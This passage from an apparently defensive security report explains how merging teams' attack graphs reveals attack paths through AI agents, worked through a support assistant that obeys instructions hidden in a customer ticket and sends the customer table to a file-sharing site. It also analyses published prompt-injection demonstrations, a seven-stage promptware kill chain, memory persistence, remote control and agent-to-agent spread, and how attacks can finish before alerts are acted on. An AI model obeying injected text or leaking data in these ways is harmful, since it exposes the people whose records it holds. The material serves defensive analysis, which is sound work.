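If E stands for a set of connections after the renaming, the joined graph is

E = E(application) ∪ E(AI engineering) ∪ E(identity) ∪ E(network)

A path exists if all its connections are in E, whichever team supplied them. Reviewing each team's map separately can find only paths that lie entirely within one of the four sets, so it would miss this one.

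Some arrows in the table show the outsider gaining influence over what the assistant does, and others show data flowing back to the outsider. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping these apart, with one graph for who has delegated authority to whom and another for where content came from and where it can go. A system should consult both when an agent calls a tool. The query about the customer table passes the authority check because the service account has permission, but it fails the origin check because the request came from a stranger's ticket. A search of the joined graph should therefore look for an agent that takes in outside text, has access to private data and can send that data somewhere the outsider can read it (Willison's trifecta).

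The program also needs rules that span the teams' areas. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) makes this point about the software supply chain, the outside code and tools that go into a company's software. The paper reports only two known earlier attempts to connect the supply chain with the networks that run the software. MulVAL cannot currently make the connection because it has no rules for how tampering spreads from one software component to the next. Similarly, even if all six records above were correct, the program would find no attack path if no rule allowed text in a ticket to cause a database query.

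### What goes wrong in the merge

Even careful teams can record the same thing under different names or with conflicting details. *Survey and Open Problems in Privacy Preserving Knowledge Graph* (2020), which deals with merging databases of linked facts, gives the example of a man who is Jim, aged 25, in one database and Jimmy, aged 35, in another. A similar conflict could easily arise over the support assistant. AI engineering might write in its design document that the service account can read only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, while the identity team's export shows that it can read the whole table. The export is closer to the live setting and should go into the graph. The disagreement is also worth reporting, because people have been relying on a restriction that does not exist.

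Having a program match similar names might have caught the two names for one agent in ATAG's trip planner, but a wrong match creates a path that no attacker could follow. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system for investigating intrusions into cloud services that adds a point or connection to its graph only if an observed record supports it. The system connects one identity to another only when the identity system returns an explicit chain of roles, never because the names follow a pattern.

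Teams can also describe a connection in the same words but mean different things. The network team may use "can reach the database" to mean that traffic gets through, while the identity team uses it to mean that the login works. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) hypothesizes that two people who separately draw an attack tree of the same scenario will produce completely different trees. This may be too strong, but it is a good reason to write down what each type of connection means before anyone starts drawing.

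Permissions go out of date too. Suppose each of the six records has a 95% chance of still being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all six are correct is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, and it is lower for longer paths. One remedy is to give temporary connections their own label. *Threat Modelling in Internet of Things (IoT) Environment Using Dynamic Attack Graphs* (2023) does this for a patient whose medical devices join a clinic's network. The program puts the new connections in a separate category so that it can split the patient's graph from the clinic's when the patient leaves. A company could label a contractor's three-month access the same way.

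Having the owners confirm each step will catch a stale record that has produced a false path, but not one that has hidden a real path, because nobody asks them about paths the search didn't find. Unrecorded agents cause the same problem. If somebody in the sales department builds an agent without recording it, no team's map includes it, and the search will miss any attack path that runs through it. The company has to look for such agents in other records, for instance by comparing the accounts that query the customer table with the accounts on the map. Even this fails if the agent uses its builder's own login, since its queries then look like the builder's.

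Some facts are missing from every team's map because nobody knows them. For example, no team may know whether this month's version of the model still follows instructions in tickets, or whether employees read the assistant's draft replies before sending them. If the graph omits connections that depend on these facts, every path on it will be well supported, but the search will miss paths that use those connections. It seems better to include them, marked "unconfirmed", and run the search both with and without them. If a path appears only when they are included, the company knows which question to settle next.

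### Four minutes and a half-hour triage

The joined graph so far shows where an attacker can go, but not whether anyone would notice in time. To show that too, the owners can give each step a duration and a probability of raising an alert. The figures here are invented, and times are measured from when the assistant opens the ticket.

| Step | Duration | Ends at | Chance of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
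| The model reads the ticket and follows it | 1 minute | Minute 1 | 0 |
| The assistant queries the whole customer table | 2 minutes | Minute 3 | 0.3 |
| The assistant sends the records to the file-sharing site | 1 minute | Minute 4 | 0.2 |

Each alert comes when its step ends. If the alerts are independent,

chance of no alert = (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.56

so the attack goes unnoticed in 56% of runs. In the other 44%, the earliest alert comes at minute 3. If an analyst takes 30 minutes to triage it, meaning to judge whether it is real and urgent, the answer comes at minute 33 or later, and the records left at minute 4. The triage may prevent a repeat, but it saves nothing in this run.

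If a program suspends the assistant within 30 seconds of an alert about the query, it acts by minute 3½, before the sending step has ended, and stops 30% of runs. It has to suspend the assistant, not just disable the database account, because the query is over by then. The 30% includes runs stopped partway through the transfer. If the assistant sends the records one after another, up to half of them could already have been sent.

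An alert helps only if the company can respond before the attack finishes. If the company raised the chance of an alert on sending from 0.2 to 0.9, the share of runs with some alert would rise from 44% to 93%, but the share it stops would stay at 30% because the sending alert always comes too late. It would do better to make the query alert come earlier, after the first ten customers' records instead of after the last.

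Assuming independence matters less here than it did for success rates. If both alerts depend on the same log-forwarding service, they may fail together, and the share of runs with no alert could rise from 56% to as much as 70%. Automatic suspension would still stop 30% of runs, since it depends only on the query alert.

If the company handles 2,000 genuine tickets a day and one in a thousand sets off the query alert, automatic suspension will stop the assistant twice a day unnecessarily. There will be pressure to restart it automatically, but that would let an attacker try again after each suspension. An attacker with a 70% chance of success each time has a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) of getting through at least once in two attempts. The assistant should stay off until somebody has found the ticket responsible.

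Limiting the service account to the ticket's own customer does not depend on an alert or on how fast the attacker moves, because it removes the account's connection to the full table and every attack path that uses that connection. An attacker might still get one record by submitting a ticket in a customer's name. That depends on how the ticket system establishes who wrote a ticket, which the application team would also need to explain.

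The query alert itself depends on joined records, because a program has to link the queries in the database log to one ticket in the assistant's log. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) builds a graph to make this kind of link. It starts from a provenance graph, a time-ordered record of which programs touched which files and network addresses, and adds the agents, their messages and their tool requests. An analyst can then trace an effect on the system back to the message that led to it. The review *Harmonizing Attack Graphs and Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) makes the general point that intrusion detection can identify single anomalies but cannot relate them across a network, while attack graphs contain those relations.

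Knowing where an alert lies on a path may also speed up triage. In a user study in *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs* (2024), security analysts said they searched tickets and log portals by hand to build a timeline. When shown a path of minor scanning alerts, the analysts concluded that the attacker was probably just looking for vulnerable machines. When they also saw a forecast giving an 87.5% probability that data manipulation would follow, they advised isolating the machine and checking its data. The forecast changed their advice, but the study doesn't show that the new advice was right, and the analysts were answering questions rather than handling a live attack.

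### Attack–defence trees

Researchers have a notation for putting defences and attacks in one diagram. An attack–defence tree is an attack tree with added points for the defender's measures. Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, credit the idea to Kordy and colleagues, and define it with one new element, the inhibition gate. This gate joins an attack step to a defence:

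output = (the step succeeds) AND NOT (the defence is active)

The attacker can also have gates. In one example, regular software updates block two ways of stealing a user's credentials, but an attacker can disable the updates by hijacking the system that translates internet names into addresses. The example includes no defence against blackmailing the user. However, the attacker needs both the credentials and a decryption key, so protecting the key blocks every route, including blackmail.

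Copae and colleagues add costs for the defender. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the defender had unlimited money. Their programs compute a Pareto front, which is the set of options left after discarding any that another option equals or beats at no greater cost. For the support assistant, suppose an attacker needs an hour to write the ticket and an hour to set up the file-sharing account. If the file-sharing exit is closed, the attacker can spend eight hours working out how to get the records into a draft reply that an employee will send without reading. The defender's costs are in days of engineering.

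| Defence | Defender's cost | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 days | 2 hours |
| Outbound rule allows only the company's own folder | 2 days | 9 hours |
| Account limited to the ticket's own customer | 5 days | None in the tree |
| Both | 7 days | None in the tree |

The first three rows form the front. Doing both takes two more days and, according to the tree, gains nothing. A cautious company might still do both in case the tree is missing a branch.

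In a plain tree, the program can work upwards from the lowest branches. If one defence blocks steps in several branches, the program must count its cost only once, so Copae and colleagues use a different method, based on a compact encoding of yes-or-no choices. They tested both methods on randomly generated trees of up to 325 points and showed that the calculation is feasible, but an analyst would still have to find believable costs for a real system.

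An inhibition gate is either open or shut, so it can represent the limit on the service account but not an alert that comes at minute 3. *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees* (2015) has separate points for detecting a step and for mitigating it, and treats the duration of an attack step as random. The chance that a step has finished by time t is

P(X < t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

where a larger λ means a faster attacker. This changes the result for the support assistant. If sending takes one minute on average and not exactly one minute, it lasts longer than 30 seconds in only e^(−0.5), or 61%, of cases. A suspension that comes 30 seconds after the query alert then stops 0.3 × 0.61, or about 18%, of runs instead of 30%. The formula also implies that any attacker succeeds eventually, which is reasonable for guessing a password but not for a permission that the account simply lacks.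 According to a survey, *Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security* (2022), other researchers have combined time, cost and probability in attack–defence trees and used model checkers to answer questions about them, with case studies as illustrations.

### Attack Flow as a common format

Teams that want to exchange paths need a file format as well as a method of calculation. Attack Flow, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, is a machine-readable language for describing how one step of an attack leads to the next. According to the Center's *Language* page, a flow consists mainly of actions (what the attacker did), assets (what the action used or changed), conditions and operators. A condition splits the flow according to whether something is true, such as whether an action succeeded. An operator joins branches with AND or OR. Each part can record its creator, its sources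 and a confidence value from 0 (speculation) to 100 (certainty), and actions can also have start and end times.

These fields cover much of what the joined graph needs. In the support assistant's flow, the ticket would be an action, followed by the condition "the model follows the instructions". An AND operator would join "the assistant has the records" to "the file-sharing site accepts them", and sending the records would come next. The confidence value covers only whether a record is correct, so a company that is certain an attack works one time in fifty would have to record that rate somewhere else.

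The fourth version of *Attack Flow* (Cunningham and Robbins, 2026) came out in July 2026. It has tags that show whether defenders detected a step and whether anyone has repaired the weakness behind it, and it supports techniques from ATLAS as well as ATT&CK. Teams can also mark a flow to show who may see it. These features suit a path that passes from a red team to a detection team and then to the engineers who must fix something.

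Two other new features need more caution. A language model can draft a flow from a written report, and a second program suggests techniques that tend to occur with those already in the flow. Cunningham and Robbins say the team should check the draft against the source material. The suggestions come from other people's incidents, so they are leads to investigate and not evidence about the current incident. Attack Flow also does not discover paths in a system, so somebody has to know or suspect a path before drawing it.

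### Identity graphs and AI agents

Some companies already automatically compute the identity graph, the part of the joined graph that shows which accounts can take control of which other accounts and machines. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) traces the idea to a 2009 paper by Dunagan, Zheng and Simon on the "identity snowball attack" in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the accounts and machines in a company network. BloodHound, the best-known tool, takes accounts, machines and permissions from the directory and draws connections such as "belongs to this group", "administers this machine" and "has a session open on this machine". An administrator can then see how an ordinary account leads to control of the whole network.

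SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, now sells an extension for AI agents on Microsoft's platforms. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, describes an employee who has few permissions but may use a certain agent. The agent logs in to other services with the credentials of the colleague who built it, and that colleague can access sensitive data. Each of the three settings is reasonable on its own, but together they let the employee reach the data through the agent. If the agent is also open to anyone with the link, a stranger can do the same. Shamir notes that one team may review the public access and another the credentials, and each may find its own setting acceptable.

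The mechanism is credible, since Microsoft's own documentation, as Shamir reports it, confirms that such agents use the builder's credentials. How often it matters is unclear. SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026) says that different teams "often" own the settings in question but gives no count, and Shamir's examples are illustrations, not findings from customers' systems. SpecterOps' advertisement *Secure your AI Enterprise* cites 110 million identities, five billion trust relationships and 650 billion attack paths. The last figure, about 130 paths per relationship, measures very little, because the number of paths multiplies wherever a graph branches and a single repair can remove millions of them.

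An identity graph can also overstate what an attacker gains, because it links an agent to its builder's account without showing how much of the account's access the agent's tools expose. If an agent's only tool looks up opening hours, a user can get only opening hours, even if the builder's account can do much more. For the support assistant, the account's full access is the right measure because the query tool accepts any customer. The identity team cannot tell from the permissions what an agent's tools allow, so AI engineering has to supply that information.

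The extension leaves out connections that its makers cannot yet confirm. It records that an agent acts as somebody else only when it has verified the credential setting, and it does not yet cover several other relations, including the sharing of connections between users. Shamir defends these omissions as necessary to give administrators connections they can rely on. This is a sensible choice for a tool used to decide what to repair first, but it means that finding no paths is weak evidence that an agent is safe. BeyondTrust, a competitor of SpecterOps, also puts agents, their tools and their knowledge sources into an identity graph in *Identity Security Insights 26.05*, with connections to the agents' creators and co-authors.

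The path through the support assistant also depends on a model that follows strangers' text and on an outbound network rule, so neither vendor's identity data would be enough to find it. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) proposes a more general arrangement for AI agents that carry out penetration tests. One database holds all the connections with the evidence for each, and different types of connection are used to answer different questions. Finding out who can reach the most valuable machine means following logins, permissions and trust between networks, while finding out where an attacker can go next means following the connections between attack steps. A company could give its teams separate views of a joined graph in the same way.

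### Merging maps between companies

An attack path may also pass through a supplier or a customer, and companies are less willing to reveal their weaknesses to each other than teams within the same company are. Hogan, Luther and colleagues point out in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Cooperative Cyber Risk Assessment* that sharing this information could damage a company's security and reputation. They propose secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing that data to each other.

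Dak Albab, Issa and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Secure Multi-Party Network Vulnerability Analysis via Symbolic Optimization*, applied the method to a simple question: how many connections lie between each of my machines and the nearest vulnerable machine anywhere? The rule is that a machine's distance is the smaller of its current value and its nearest neighbour's distance plus one, and the program repeats this until nothing changes. They assume that everybody knows which gateways link the companies and that all else is private. The calculation has three stages:

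1. Each company calculates, on its own computers, the distance from each of its gateways to its nearest vulnerable machine, and the distances between its gateways.
2. The companies combine these figures under encryption, and each learns the new distances for its own gateways only.
3. Each company uses those distances to update the machines inside its network.

Suppose a contractor has a vulnerable machine two connections behind its gateway. The contractor's gateway is linked to the first of a supplier's two gateways, which are three connections apart. The supplier's second gateway is linked to the company's gateway. The distance from the vulnerable machine to the company's gateway is therefore 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 7. The company learns this distance but not whose machine it is. If the supplier left out the distance between its gateways, the company would wrongly conclude that no threat could reach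 it from the contractor.

Dividing the calculation into stages makes the method usable. For three networks with a total of 32,378 points, the calculation took 43 seconds with 34 gateways and 62 minutes with 220. Doing everything under encryption took more than 24 hours, compared with about two seconds without any protection. Dak Albab and colleagues used maps of internet routing, not company networks, and chose the gateways at random.

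The company in the example knows that something is seven connections away, but because the method conceals the machine's owner, it cannot ask the owner to confirm the steps or repair the machine. The concealment also requires several partners, since with only two companies the origin is obvious. Dak Albab and colleagues assume that every party follows the procedure honestly, so a company that hid a vulnerable machine would lead the others to think they were safer than they are. The number of connections also does not reflect permissions or whether a model obeys instructions in a ticket. This evidence suggests that companies can jointly learn that they are exposed, but cannot yet trace a path through each other's AI agents without disclosing more.

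Sharing observations is easier than sharing maps. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) lists several levels of disclosure between two partners, ranging from sharing only the attacker addresses both have seen, to adding the events connected with those addresses, to sharing all their data. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) extends the most cautious level to many organisations. Each organisation learns only which addresses on its own list have also been seen by enough of the others. This can reveal a campaign in progress, but it would do little against the outsider in the example, who only needs to submit a ticket like any other customer.

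### A map that attackers would want

A joined graph creates a risk of its own, because an intruder who steals it learns which accounts to take over and in what order. Attackers can also build a graph without stealing one. In *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of language models as red-team attackers, an agent that begins with a single foothold and no knowledge of the company builds an attack graph from what it finds. But this reconnaissance takes time and may set off alerts, and a stolen graph would let the attacker avoid both problems.

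An intruder might also alter the graph. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) examined a production database of about 42 million points that AI agents consulted for facts about a company's source code. The agents' tools shared one database session without separate permissions for each user, so anyone with a valid login could change the data. If a joined graph had the same flaw, an intruder could delete a connection, and later searches would miss any attack path that depended on it.

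A company can reduce both risks by not keeping a complete graph. Each team stores its own map, and a program merges the maps only during a search and saves only the paths it finds. Each team sees the steps it owns and the steps on either side, and only the merging program can write to the results. The graph needs to record that an account exists and what it can do, but never its password. Shamir says that BloodHound's collector for agents reads no credentials. The saved paths are still sensitive, but there should be far fewer of them than connections in the full graph, and the company can delete each path after fixing it.

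A company that wants an outside service to analyse its attack graph could also encrypt the graph. *PP–GSM* (2023) describes attack graphs that a service can evaluate without decrypting them. Generating one for a network of 60 machines took an average of 1,078 seconds, or about 18 minutes. The time grows in proportion to the number of machines, so 6,000 machines would take about 30 hours, which is too slow for a graph that has to reflect daily changes.

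Upkeep is the harder part of the objection to answer. *Graphene* (2023) notes that the definitions behind an attack graph need regular updates as new kinds of attack appear, and the system itself also changes. Commercial tools do part of this work. Risky Business' *SpecterOps BloodHound Enterprise* gives a price of about $20,000 a year at the low end and $100,000 to $300,000 for organisations with 50,000 to 100,000 users, though the site carries sponsored interviews with the company. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) says that some commercial attack-graph platforms keep their methods secret, which makes their scores hard to trace.

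A small joined graph takes much less work. A company could begin with one valuable asset, such as the customer table, and include only the agents and accounts that can reach it. Of the six connections in the support assistant's path, four come from settings that a program could export every night. Somebody would have to check the other two by hand. After every change of model, they would test whether the new model follows instructions in tickets, and they would occasionally check whether the file-sharing site still lets anyone open an account.

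## What collections of published attacks show

The rules behind an attack graph come largely from attacks that researchers have published. Several groups collect these attacks and sort them by technique, by how far the attacker got, or by which parts of the system the attack passed through. A security team can check a collection for kinds of steps that its own graph lacks.

### What ATLAS lists

MITRE's ATLAS sorts attacks on AI systems by tactic and technique. A tactic is the attacker's reason for taking a step, such as getting in or getting data out. A technique is a way of doing it, such as planting instructions in a document that the model will read. ATLAS follows the layout of MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as "grounded in real-world observations". But ATLAS also includes techniques that have worked only in research, and since autumn 2025 it has given each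 technique a maturity level. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the first level, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

The catalogue is growing fast. Version 5.0.0, from autumn 2025, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. Version 5.1.0, from November, had 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which also mentions a version 5.4.0 from February 2026. MITRE has since switched to monthly releases, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), so newer versions will have replaced 5.4.0. An undated page by EC-Council, a training organisation, gives 16 tactics, 170 techniques and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, which the other counts list separately.

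AI agents account for much of the recent work. MITRE wrote the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents with Zenity, which sells agent security. Cunningham and Dotter count more than 45 new ones from a wider project with industry, which also covered language models in general. The catalogue now includes poisoning an agent's memory and stealing data through its tools. But in *SoK*, their overview of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun match their own categories to ATLAS and find no direct equivalent for an attack that spreads from agent to agent.

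A path through an AI agent will often need entries from both ATLAS and ATT&CK, because an attacker may get in through a prompt and continue with an ordinary stolen account. The boundary between the two catalogues is also moving, as version 20 of ATT&CK, from October 2026, adds techniques that involve AI. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques for company networks in that version. Few official links connect the catalogues. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) assesses 333 ATT&CK techniques, finds explicit cross-references in ATLAS for 33 and infers matches for the other 300. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a chain that needs a third MITRE catalogue, for industrial equipment, because the attacker enters through ordinary IT, blinds an AI detector and then disrupts a physical process.

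Even complete catalogues would not contain attack paths. The attack on the support assistant matches three kinds of entry: instructions hidden in outside text, misuse of an agent's tool, and theft of data through a tool. The same three entries might apply to a second company that has no such path, because the agent that reads its tickets cannot access its database. An attack graph's rules connect one step to the next, but an analyst who has only a list of techniques must work out the connections. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) worked them out for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Its staff matched the attacks to ATLAS techniques and drew the flow from one technique to the next, which let them identify the chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on.

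### The seven stages of promptware

A kill chain puts the stages of an attack in order, which a catalogue does not. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection has grown from a trick for changing a chatbot's answer into a way of delivering malware. They call this malware "promptware", meaning text, images or sound that make a model carry out malicious actions with the permissions of its application. They divide an attack into seven stages but do not discuss which teams are involved, so the last two columns of the table show how the stages would apply to a company organised like the support assistant's.

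| Stage | What happens | Who could block it | Who would have a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters what the model reads | Application, AI engineering | Application (the ticket), AI engineering (the prompt) |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do what its training or instructions forbid | AI engineering | AI engineering |
| Reconnaissance | The text has the model find out which tools and data it can use | AI engineering | AI engineering (tool calls) |
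| Persistence | The text survives in a memory or a document and works again later | AI engineering for memory, application for documents | The same teams, if they log changes |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Network | Network, AI engineering |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, users or applications | Identity, and the owners of the next system | Both sides, each with half |
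| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, moves money or runs code | Identity, network | Application (database log), network |

Promptware shares some stage names with the Lockheed Martin chain, but the stages work differently. Reconnaissance is the attacker's first step in the Lockheed Martin chain. In promptware it happens after entry, through injected text that prompts the model for information about its surroundings. Attackers who already know their target can skip this stage.

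Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. In the weaker kind, the malicious text waits in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document until the application retrieves it. In the stronger kind, it enters the assistant's long-term memory and influences every later conversation. Command and control depends on persistence and on an application that fetches text from the internet. In an October 2024 demonstration, a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep checking pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for new commands. A network team could hardly block GitHub, and with a hosted assistant it might not see the requests at all, because they would come from the supplier's servers.

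The term "privilege escalation" can mislead an identity team. It usually means gaining an account with more rights, but Brodt and colleagues use it for jailbreaking, in which the attacker bypasses the model's safeguards. Their chain has no separate stage for the support assistant's over-broad service account. Querying every customer's record and sending the records out both fall under "actions on objective". An analyst would therefore count two or three stages in this attack, although it crosses the areas of four teams. The number of stages doesn't reliably indicate how many teams would have to cooperate to see an attack.

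Brodt and colleagues also reviewed defences for each stage. They found plenty of work on keeping malicious text out and on resisting jailbreaks, but only three kinds of defence against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. All the defences that fully prevented a step made the application noticeably less useful. The gap in the later stages may be smaller in practice than in research on language models, since identity and network teams already limit what accounts can read and where servers can connect.

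### How the 36 cases divide

Brodt and colleagues then coded 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, recording which stages each attack included. Adding up the rows of their table gives these totals:

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | With persistence | With lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 12 | 8 |

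Nine attacks had five stages, and none had six. Brodt and colleagues give inconsistent counts for their main result, the number of attacks with four or more stages. The count is at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction, while the table adds up to 22. The introduction may use the figure for the last period alone, which is 15. The table is the best of the three sources because a reader can check it case by case.

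Counting the attacks by combination of stages shows more clearly what they were like. All 36 include initial access and actions on objective, so they differ only in the stages between those two.

| Stages between entry and objective | Attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Jailbreaking | 11 |
| Jailbreaking, persistence | 9 |
| Jailbreaking, lateral movement | 4 |
| Jailbreaking, persistence, lateral movement | 6 |
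| Jailbreaking, persistence, command and control | 2 |
| Jailbreaking, reconnaissance, lateral movement | 1 |

The last five rows make up the 22. All of them include persistence or lateral movement, so the reported growth in attack length is growth in these two stages. Reconnaissance and command and control hardly contribute.

The number of long attacks therefore depends heavily on what counts as persistence. Brodt and colleagues count a message in a public Slack channel, since it stays there until Slack's assistant retrieves it. They do not count the poisoned web pages in the 2023 attacks on Bing Chat, although those also stayed in place until they were read. The distinction is defensible because the Slack message sits in the victim's own workspace, but another coder might well decide differently. Nine attacks have only this weaker kind of persistence. If it were excluded, five of them would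 drop to three stages, and 5 of the 12 attacks in 2024 and 12 of the 21 later ones would still count as long.

The trend is less certain than it appears in the first table. The figure of zero for 2023 is based on only three cases. The share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% in the last period, but recoding three of the later attacks as having fewer than four stages would remove the difference. Brodt and colleagues conclude that persistence and lateral movement have become standard components of such attacks. Their conclusion is arguable for persistence, but lateral movement appears in only 8 of the 21 latest cases.

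### Five paths through the components

Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide up attacks by the route they take through an agent's components. In *SoK* they describe five reference paths:

1. A user's prompt makes the model misuse a tool.
2. Instructions in outside content, such as a web page or an email, make the model misuse a tool.
3. The attacker uses one tool to prepare the ground for another, for example by having one write a file that the other later reads.
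4. The attacker poisons a collection of documents, and a later query retrieves the poisoned text.
5. A compromised agent passes malicious instructions to other agents.

The ticket attack on the support assistant follows the second path. If the attacker first plants the instruction in the company's wiki and then asks an innocent question about refunds, the attack follows the start of the fourth path. In the kill chain, the same change would appear as an added persistence stage. An incident responder would probably find the stage more useful, because they need to know whether the attack will start again after a restart. Someone working out whose logs to request would prefer the path, because it identifies components that have owners.

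The same attack can look very different under the two schemes. AgentFlayer, a demonstration from August 2025, used a ticket in a work-tracking system to make a coding assistant reveal credentials. Brodt and colleagues code it as a five-stage attack, one of the longest in their collection. Under the reference paths, it would be an ordinary example of the second path, and perhaps of the third if the stolen credentials opened another service.

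Dehghantanha and Homayoun come closer to an attack graph in one respect, since they list typical preconditions for each way in. Cloud credentials with too many permissions lead to the third path, and from there to lateral movement or large bills. This precondition involves the identity team, which the kill chain largely leaves out. They also observe that the third path is hard to detect because each step can look harmless on its own. Detection is even harder if the two tools belong to different teams.

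One proposal is to score a system by the smallest number of connections between any untrusted input and any privileged action, with a higher score being better because the attacker faces more barriers. But a connection is only a barrier if something there can stop the attack. A company could raise its score without adding a barrier, by adding an agent that passes on everything it receives.

Their selection of sources is easier to follow than that of Brodt and colleagues, who call their cases "prominent" but describe no search procedure. Two researchers independently screened about 100 candidates, and about 40 were read in full. They graded each source from A, for peer-reviewed work with materials that others can check, to D, for industry reports. They rated the evidence for attacks through tools and retrieval mostly A or B, and the evidence for defences against multi-agent attacks mostly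 C. However, they say the five paths cover most observed exploits but give no count for any path, so readers cannot tell how common the fifth path is.

### From publications to real attacks

Most of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers, who attacked a product, usually told the supplier and then published. Judging by the reference list, Johann Rehberger produced 12 of them. Nassi, who wrote the kill chain paper with three others, co-wrote three more. Those three each have five stages and make up a third of the longest attacks in the table. The table therefore partly reflects what a small group of specialists chose to work on. There is nothing improper in this, as people who study an attack closely tend to be the ones who extend it. Some of the targets were not commercial products. One is listed only as a multi-agent system and another as an application that uses generative AI.

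Researchers also have little reason to publish the same attack twice. In 2023, a web page that could make a chatbot leak data was news. By 2025, a researcher who wanted attention needed an attack that did more, such as surviving in memory or spreading to other users. Published attacks would therefore have grown longer even if criminals' methods had not changed.

The effect on the proportions can be large. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 short attacks and 10 long ones, and somebody writes up 1% of the short attacks and all of the long ones. The published collection then has ten of each, so long attacks make up half of it, although they were about 1% of all attacks. These figures are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, so a company cannot use the 71% in the last period to calculate the share of long attacks it should expect.

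The table also omits failed attempts. In November 2024, Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, transferred $47,000 to someone who posed as an administrator. It was the 482nd attempt on Freysa, but the table lists only that one. This is one of the few entries in which real money was transferred, and it has only three stages, so a short attack can be costly.

In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) combined 20 public datasets into 444,498 distinct attack instructions, including everything that contestants submitted to two prompt-injection competitions. Only about 2% of those submissions achieved their objective, whereas every attack works in a collection that leaves out failures. The 2% figure is not the success rate of real attackers, since contestants can experiment freely. Damianakis and Psounis also found that contestants in one competition favoured methods that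 the usual test sets cover thinly, so even a large collection can be unrepresentative of what people try when they have a goal.

To count attacks in the wild, researchers need to know how many places they searched. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 prompt injections, or about one in 100,000. They also cite Google's measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. These figures are better evidence of attackers' behaviour than the kill chain's table, but they cover only the first stage. A planted instruction may never reach an agent, or the agent may read it without acting on it.

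These biases hardly matter when the table is used to show that a step is possible, because one sound demonstration against a certain product is enough, however the researcher chose it. In the table, promptware that copied itself from one email assistant to another appeared in March 2024, promptware that explored its surroundings in August, and remote control through an assistant's memory in October. A company that last reviewed its assistant in 2023 should therefore look again for paths that use its memory or its connections to other agents. The dates also reflect when products gained the features that these attacks need, such as memory.

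### What a single chain leaves out

Brodt and colleagues offer their seven-stage chain as an aid to thinking, and say attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time. The 36 attacks in their table include seven different combinations of stages. This variation limits the old advice that breaking one link stops the attack. Blocking command and control completely would have affected two of the 36 attacks, and blocking lateral movement would have affected 11. Only entry and objective occur in all 36, which is almost true by definition, because an attack with no way in or no effect would not have been listed.

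A chain also doesn't show how an attack branches. The March 2024 demonstration, a worm called Morris II, made an email assistant copy the malicious text into outgoing messages, which then infected the recipients' assistants. Each recipient could infect others, and every infected mailbox was another place to steal data from. In the table, this is one entry under lateral movement, however many mailboxes the worm reaches. An attack graph would have a point for each mailbox, and an incident responder needs that detail to know whom to warn.

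The stage counts also omit steps that happen outside the model. In two demonstrations, against Anthropic's Claude and the coding agent Devin, a web page led the agent to run code that installed conventional malware, which gave the attacker lasting access and a remote channel. Brodt and colleagues count three stages for each, because the access and the channel no longer depended on prompts. An attack that leaves an instruction in a chatbot's memory therefore gets a higher count than one that takes over a computer. They acknowledge this and say that running code may begin a new kill chain, but a company's attack path has to include both chains. The AI engineering team might see the first chain and the detection team the second, with nothing in either team's records to connect them.

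Other missing steps involve people and paperwork. In one demonstration, an injected instruction led GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to add a hidden flaw to a program, and the flaw could get past a human reviewer. That attack path requires the reviewer's approval, but the chain has no stage for it.

ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, comes closest to the support assistant. The researchers submitted their text through a web form for new customers and sent the customer data to an address on the approved list. The address's registration had expired, so they bought it for $5. ATLAS covers such preparations under a tactic called resource development, but the promptware chain begins only when the attacker sets out to inject the prompt. An analyst who worked through the chain's seven stages could examine the form, the model and the data without checking who owned the addresses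 on the list.

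## Laboratory experiments and red-team exercises

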